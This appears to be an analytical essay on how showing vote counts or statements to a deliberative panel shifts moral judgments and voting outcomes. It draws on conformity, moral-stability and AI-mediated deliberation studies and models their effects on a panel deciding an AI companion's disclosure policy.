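The experiment didn't assign people to the majority or the minority, so some of the difference may reflect the kind of people who hold unusual opinions. But the pattern remains after adjusting for participants' initial confidence and several personal traits. In the statistical model for changed verdicts, each ten-point rise in the share of users who disagreed multiplied the odds of a change by about 1.6. On the companion panel, an opponent would see that 64% disagree with her, and a supporter would see that 36% do, so under this model the opponent's odds of switching would be about 3.5 times the supporter's.

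### Seeing how certain the others are

Chen and colleagues used a language model to judge from users' comments how certain they were. When participants saw only these certainty figures, 18.5% of judgments weakened if the other side was more certain and 5.3% if it was not. Certainty mattered less when participants also saw how many people were on each side:

| Participant's position, when both figures were visible | Own side at least as certain | Own side less certain |
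|---|---|---|
| In the majority | 4.0% weakened | 11.7% weakened |
| In the minority | 18.1% weakened | 20.3% weakened |

Chen and colleagues suggest that the confidence of like-minded people may help a minority resist pressure. The evidence is thin, because the difference between 18.1% and 20.3% could easily be chance. Minority judgments weakened more often, at 27.3%, among participants who saw only the division of opinion, which gives the idea some support. But that figure covers everyone in the minority, including those whose side was less certain. Certainty made a clearer difference to the majority.

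Suppose the nine opponents on the companion panel are much more certain than the 16 supporters. These results suggest that if organisers showed only the certainty figures, supporters would waver more than opponents. If organisers also showed the count, opponents would probably waver more. The organisers could therefore influence which side loses votes by choosing which true figures to show.

In these dilemmas, participants judged whether a stranger had behaved badly, which is different from setting a rule for an AI system that many people use, and nothing depended on their answers. They answered the second time within minutes, so the experiment can't show whether the changes lasted. Some participants dismissed Reddit users as unrepresentative. A panel member might give more weight to 24 people she has spent a weekend with, and might also care more about what they think of her.

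### Four reasons to change an answer

A changed vote can have at least four causes:

- *Learning from others.* An opponent may take the 16 votes as evidence that she has overlooked something.
- *Wanting to conform.* She may dislike being in the minority, or fear that the others will think badly of her.
- *Reconsidering.* The result may prompt her to think the question through again and reach a different answer for her own reasons.
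- *Instability.* She may be close to undecided and give different answers on different occasions, whatever anyone shows her.

In Chen and colleagues' control group, 3.2% of verdicts changed without any information about other people, which gives a baseline for instability and the effect of answering twice. Participants who saw how others voted may also have learned something, felt pressured or been prompted to think again, and the experiment can't separate these causes.

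Participants' own explanations don't establish why they changed their minds either, because people may not know why or may prefer not to admit that they followed the crowd. Participants explained nearly two thirds of their second answers in writing, and about a third of the explanations from people who saw only the division of opinion mentioned it. Some took an even split as a reason for doubt, while one who kept her verdict wrote, "I'm not swayed by other people's opinions." Participants who scored higher on a measure of intellectual humility were more likely to weaken their judgments and also more likely to strengthen them, which is consistent with reconsidering the question but doesn't rule out the other causes.

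### Conformity in public and in private

In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to compare the lengths of lines after several actors had given the same wrong answer. Participants repeated the error about a third of the time. Kundu and Cummins (2013), in *Morality and Conformity*, used the same method with moral dilemmas. Participants judged usually accepted actions as less permissible when the actors condemned them, and usually condemned actions as more permissible when the actors approved of them. The need for a group's approval can thus affect moral judgments too, but people may not believe the answers they give in front of a group.

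In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) collected public and private answers from 165 participants in Russia to the same 18 dilemmas about whether to sacrifice one person to save several. One group joined a video call with six actors, most of whom answered before the participant did. Two other groups heard recordings of a synthetic voice that they believed was an AI system, and for one of these groups the voice added a sentence or two of moral reasoning. A control group answered without hearing anyone else. On 12 of the dilemmas, the actors or the supposed AI chose answers that the researchers expected participants to reject.

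After speaking, each participant also wrote down an answer privately. In the group with human actors, 56% of spoken answers differed from the written ones, compared with 2.6% for people who heard the AI's reasons and 0.8% for people who heard only its answers. Much of the apparent agreement with the human majority was therefore compliance. If the companion panel voted by raising hands, the count could show a consensus that most members did not share.

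Venerina and colleagues report that participants conformed about as much to an AI that gave reasons as to a human majority, and less to an AI that gave none. They infer that people who heard the AI's reasons had really changed their minds, and that such changes may last longer than those made under social pressure. The small gap between public spoken answers and private written ones fits the first claim. The second is untested, because participants wrote their answers straight after speaking and nobody asked them again later. The measure of conformity is also hard to interpret, because it counts closeness to a set of reference answers as conformity, but the paper says these answers came from the control group, which was under no pressure. The comparison of public and private answers doesn't depend on that measure, so it is the more useful result for anyone designing a ballot.

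### Changing answers without any feedback

People also change their moral judgments without learning what anyone else thinks. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two patients should receive a kidney. They ran two studies, with 30 and 82 participants, that held up to ten sessions over two weeks and repeated six of the choices in every session. They swapped the patients' positions and reordered their characteristics to make the repetition harder to notice.

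How consistently participants answered depended on the question. In the larger study, they gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time on choices where nearly everyone agreed. On controversial choices, they gave a different answer 12% to 14% of the time in that study, and about 10% to 18% of the time across both studies. Their answers were less stable on choices they found difficult or took longer to make. Boerstler and colleagues also cite earlier research in which 8% to 20% of people reversed their judgment about sacrificing some people to save others.

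These figures measure how often a person departs from their usual answer. Two answers from the same person differ more often than that, because either one could be the departure. Someone who gives their less usual answer 14% of the time, independently on each occasion, gives different answers on two occasions about 24% of the time (2 × 0.14 × 0.86). If every member of the companion panel were this changeable, support would fall on average from 64% to about 57% at the second vote, because more supporters than opponents could switch. The panel would still have a 15% chance of reaching 17 votes and a 19% chance of losing its simple majority.

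This kind of instability moves a divided group towards an even split, because voters on both sides switch at the same rate. It can't by itself explain a majority that keeps growing, but it can hide that growth. If there is only one repeat vote, it can also look like a response to the results when nobody was responding to them.

Some instability may reflect real moral change. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) analysed choices about which patient should get a kidney, made by 404 people who completed at least three sessions within two weeks. When a choice was repeated, participants changed their answers 6% to 20% of the time on average, and more often when the choice involved more trade-offs. The researchers also fitted a model to each person's answers in each session, to estimate how much weight that person gave features such as years of life gained or time on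 the waiting list. The models from two sessions agreed less as the time between the sessions grew, though the relationship was weak.

Participants seemed to change in different ways. About half concentrated on fewer features over time. Others kept using many features and gave them similar weights in each session, but still answered the same question differently. A third group of 153 people changed both their answers and the weights they seemed to use. Models trained to predict this group's choices had error rates up to 16 percentage points higher than those for the most stable participants.

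It's impossible to tell from people's choices alone which changes of opinion should count. Someone who considers fewer features than before may have worked out what matters to her, or may be tired. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers need to ask people for their reasons, because an AI developer who sees two conflicting answers doesn't know whether to follow the earlier one, the later one or neither. The same problem arises when a panel votes twice, since the usual practice of counting the last vote makes sense only if members have thought further rather than grown tired of the question.

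### Does feedback make a group more accurate?

If a question has a correct answer, organisers can check whether feedback helps a group find it. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues asked 144 students in Zurich to estimate facts about Switzerland, such as crime figures (*How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect*, 2011). Each student estimated the same quantity five times. Between estimates, some saw the group's average, some saw everyone's answers and some got no feedback. With feedback, the students' estimates moved closer together and the students became more confident, but the group did not become clearly more accurate.

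Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*. They placed 1,360 people in online networks and let them revise their estimates after seeing their neighbours' estimates. In networks where everyone had equal influence, the group's average became more accurate, because people who started further from the truth tended to revise more. In networks where one central person influenced everyone, the average moved towards that person's estimate, whether or not it was accurate.

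So agreement can grow whether or not accuracy improves, depending on who changes their answers. Lorenz and colleagues' results are a reason not to treat convergence as evidence that a group is right, while those of Becker and colleagues show that influence doesn't have to make a group's judgment worse. Feedback is more likely to help when accurate people stick to their answers and nobody has much more influence than the rest.

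A yes-or-no vote leaves less room for improvement than a numerical estimate. If feedback mainly moves the minority towards the majority, the margin grows, but the majority answer and its chance of being right usually stay the same. In the earlier example, where each voter is independently right with probability 0.6, a 16–9 vote gives odds of about 17 to 1 that the majority is right. Suppose two opponents then switch because they saw the count, making it 18–7. If the votes were still independent, the odds would be about 86 to 1. But the two switched votes were based on the first count and add no new information, so the odds are still about 17 to 1.

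Organisers can measure accuracy only on the factual parts of the companion question, and Chen and colleagues don't claim that their participants' revised moral judgments were better.

### The Habermas Machine

Groups can also respond to a text instead of a count. The *Habermas Machine*, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in *AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation* (2024), is a system of language models that drafts statements for a group to endorse. It works in several steps:

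1. *Write opinions.* Each member of a small group privately writes what she thinks about a question.
2. *Draft and rank.* One model drafts several possible group statements, and another predicts how each member would rank them. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings to select the best drafts.
3. *Criticise.* Members rank the selected drafts themselves and write criticisms of the winner.
4. *Revise.* The system writes new drafts that take account of the criticisms, and the members choose among them.

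Participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. Participants' positions also moved closer together, which did not happen when they exchanged opinions without a mediator. Tessler and colleagues found that the revised statements took account of minority criticisms while respecting the majority's position.

Agreement can grow in this process because the text improves, even if nobody's values change. For example, an opponent of the companion proposal could endorse a version limited to users who had agreed to it at the start, without changing her mind about broken confidences. By contrast, opponents who switch after seeing a count of 16 to 9 accept the same text they rejected before.

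The Habermas Machine determines which disagreements to express and which to smooth over, so a fluent statement may hide a conflict that returns when someone has to apply the statement. Participants may also endorse a statement to please a mediator or finish the task. But each member can object to something specific, and anyone can compare the drafts to see whether the objection had an effect. Organisers should treat the revised statement as a new proposal and hold a fresh vote on it.

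### How switching turns 64% into 67%

A short calculation shows how much feedback can alter a result. Suppose a share *a* of the proposal's opponents and a share *b* of its supporters change sides after seeing the count. If support was *p*, it becomes

*p*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *p*)*a*.

If 12% of opponents and 2% of supporters switch, then *a* = 0.12 and *b* = 0.02. A proposal that starts with 64% support ends up with 0.64 × 0.98 + 0.36 × 0.12 = 0.670, or 67%, so it now passes a two-thirds threshold.

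A panel of 25 needs 17 votes to pass a proposal, and the average result would be 16.8. If members switch independently at these rates, the panel has a 57% chance of reaching 17 votes, so a proposal that failed in the practice vote would be more likely than not to pass in the real one.

These rates are illustrative, and real ones may be less lopsided. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, participants who saw how opinion was divided changed their verdicts in 95 of 1,072 cases. If those changes split between majority and minority in the same proportions as weakened judgments did, about 15% of the minority and 4% of the majority switched. Support would then rise from 64% to 66.7%, almost exactly two thirds. The companion proposal is close enough to the threshold that either set of rates could affect whether it passes.

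If the panel repeats the exercise and the rates stay the same, support approaches *a*/(*a* + *b*), which is 0.12/0.14, or about 86%. At that level, equal numbers of supporters and opponents switch sides in each round. The table shows how support changes from round to round when it starts at 64%, and how much initial support a proposal needs to reach two thirds by the end.

| Rounds of feedback | Support, starting at 64% | Starting support needed to reach two thirds |
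|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64.0% | 66.7% |
| 1 | 67.0% | 63.6% |
| 2 | 69.7% | 60.0% |
| 3 | 71.9% | 55.8% |
| 4 | 73.8% | 50.9% |
| 5 | 75.5% | Any majority |

After five rounds, a two-thirds rule has the same effect as a simple majority rule on the first vote. Organisers who can add a round whenever a proposal falls short can therefore get almost any proposal passed if it had a majority on the first vote.

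Any proposal that begins with a majority moves towards the same limit. Support ends up near 86% whether it starts at 51% or 80%, and it would fall towards 86% from 95%. If the proposal begins with a minority, its supporters are the ones who see that most people disagree with them. In each round, 12% of them then switch, compared with 2% of opponents, so support falls towards 14%. On a panel of 25, one round raises support from 13 votes to 14.2 on average but lowers it from 12 votes to 10.8, so one member's first vote changes the average result of the second by more than three votes.

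Switching rates are unlikely to stay constant over many rounds. People who are easily moved will probably switch early and leave more stubborn opponents behind, which would slow the majority's growth. But the shrinking minority also sees that more and more people disagree with it, and in Chen and colleagues' data, seeing more disagreement was associated with more switching. A single-round experiment can't show which effect would be stronger.

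### What feedback does under each rule

Under simple majority, showing voters the count from a practice vote rarely reverses a clear result. It mainly increases the winner's margin, which may make a divided group look settled. Close votes are the exception, because a chance lead in the practice vote can become secure. Organisers can avoid this by withholding the count when the sides are nearly level and sharing only members' reasons.

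Seeing the results is more likely to change the outcome under a supermajority rule, because feedback tends to increase a majority that is large but still short of the threshold. If organisers want a two-thirds vote to show that two thirds of the members reached the same view separately, they should apply the threshold to the first vote. If they want it to show that two thirds can support the proposal after hearing from one another, they should apply it to the last vote and fix the number of rounds in advance.

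A unanimity rule is harder to satisfy this way, because the calculated support levels off well below 100%. At 86% support, 25 independent members would all be in favour only about 2% of the time. A lone opponent, however, would see that 96% of the panel disagrees with her. If her odds of switching rose with disagreement as they did in Chen and colleagues' model, a 12% chance of switching at 64% disagreement would become about 36% at 96%. She would also know that she alone was blocking the others, a pressure the experiment didn't include.

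Under a consent rule, people who see the results may withdraw their objections before anyone has answered them. If the members who worry about abusive emergency contacts see the count and decide not to press the point, the proposal passes with the problem still in it. The chair should keep a list of objections and check whether the group has solved each one, even if the person who raised it has changed sides.

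Seeing the results can raise or lower cross-group agreement depending on whose votes members see, even with the same people and the same switching rates. Two of the eight members with a long-term illness support the proposal. If all eight see the whole panel's result of 64% support, the six opponents are in the minority, and support in their group rises on average from 25% to about 34%. If they see only their own group's result, the two supporters are in the minority, and support falls on average to about 24%.

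A proportional veto protects a minority better against pressure to conform if the minority can lose a member or two and still block an option. Under the disapproval veto core, it takes all six opponents with a long-term illness to block telling when there are five options. If each has a 12% chance of accepting telling after seeing the results, there is a 54% chance that at least one will, and the rest can't block it. The approval-weighted version needs only four opponents at the original level of approval, so the block would survive about 97% of the time.

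Weights don't remove the effect either. When each member with a long-term illness has weight 3, the proposal fails 20 to 21. After one round in which everyone sees the unweighted count, it would pass about 22 to 19 on average. Under rules that count strength of feeling, the outcome may change even if nobody switches sides, since seeing the results makes many people in the majority more confident and some in the minority less so. People filling in a scale from −10 to 10 may not separate how confident they are in a verdict from how much they care about the outcome.

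### Whether such agreement is consensus

There is a case for accepting agreement that grows this way. People are entitled to consider what others think, and someone who finds that most of a well-informed panel disagrees with her may be wise to reconsider. She may also decide to accept the majority's view even though no argument has persuaded her, which has value if the vote is meant to settle a disagreement.

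But the calculation is a strong reason not to treat the final percentage as a measure of the proposal's merits. After enough rounds, support depends on how readily each side switches and hardly at all on how many people favoured the proposal at the start. A panel that began at 13 to 12 could reach 86% support for disclosure after receiving nothing but its own vote counts. If a developer reported only the 86%, readers would reasonably assume that the case for disclosure was strong.

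Organisers can measure how much of a change in votes comes from seeing the result by showing it to a random half of respondents and asking everyone to vote again. In the wider survey of 1,000 people, 460 oppose the proposal. If about 3% of the opponents who did not see the result switched, compared with 12% of those who did, the difference would be too large to attribute to chance. A panel of 25 is too small for this test.

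They could also ask each person who switched why she did, and hold another private vote a few weeks later without showing any results. An opponent who now believes that silence endangers users, and still votes for disclosure in that later vote, has fully joined a consensus. If she switched because she was outnumbered, she has accepted the majority's decision, which can be enough to settle a dispute, but the developer still needs to answer her objection before the companion reveals anyone's secret.
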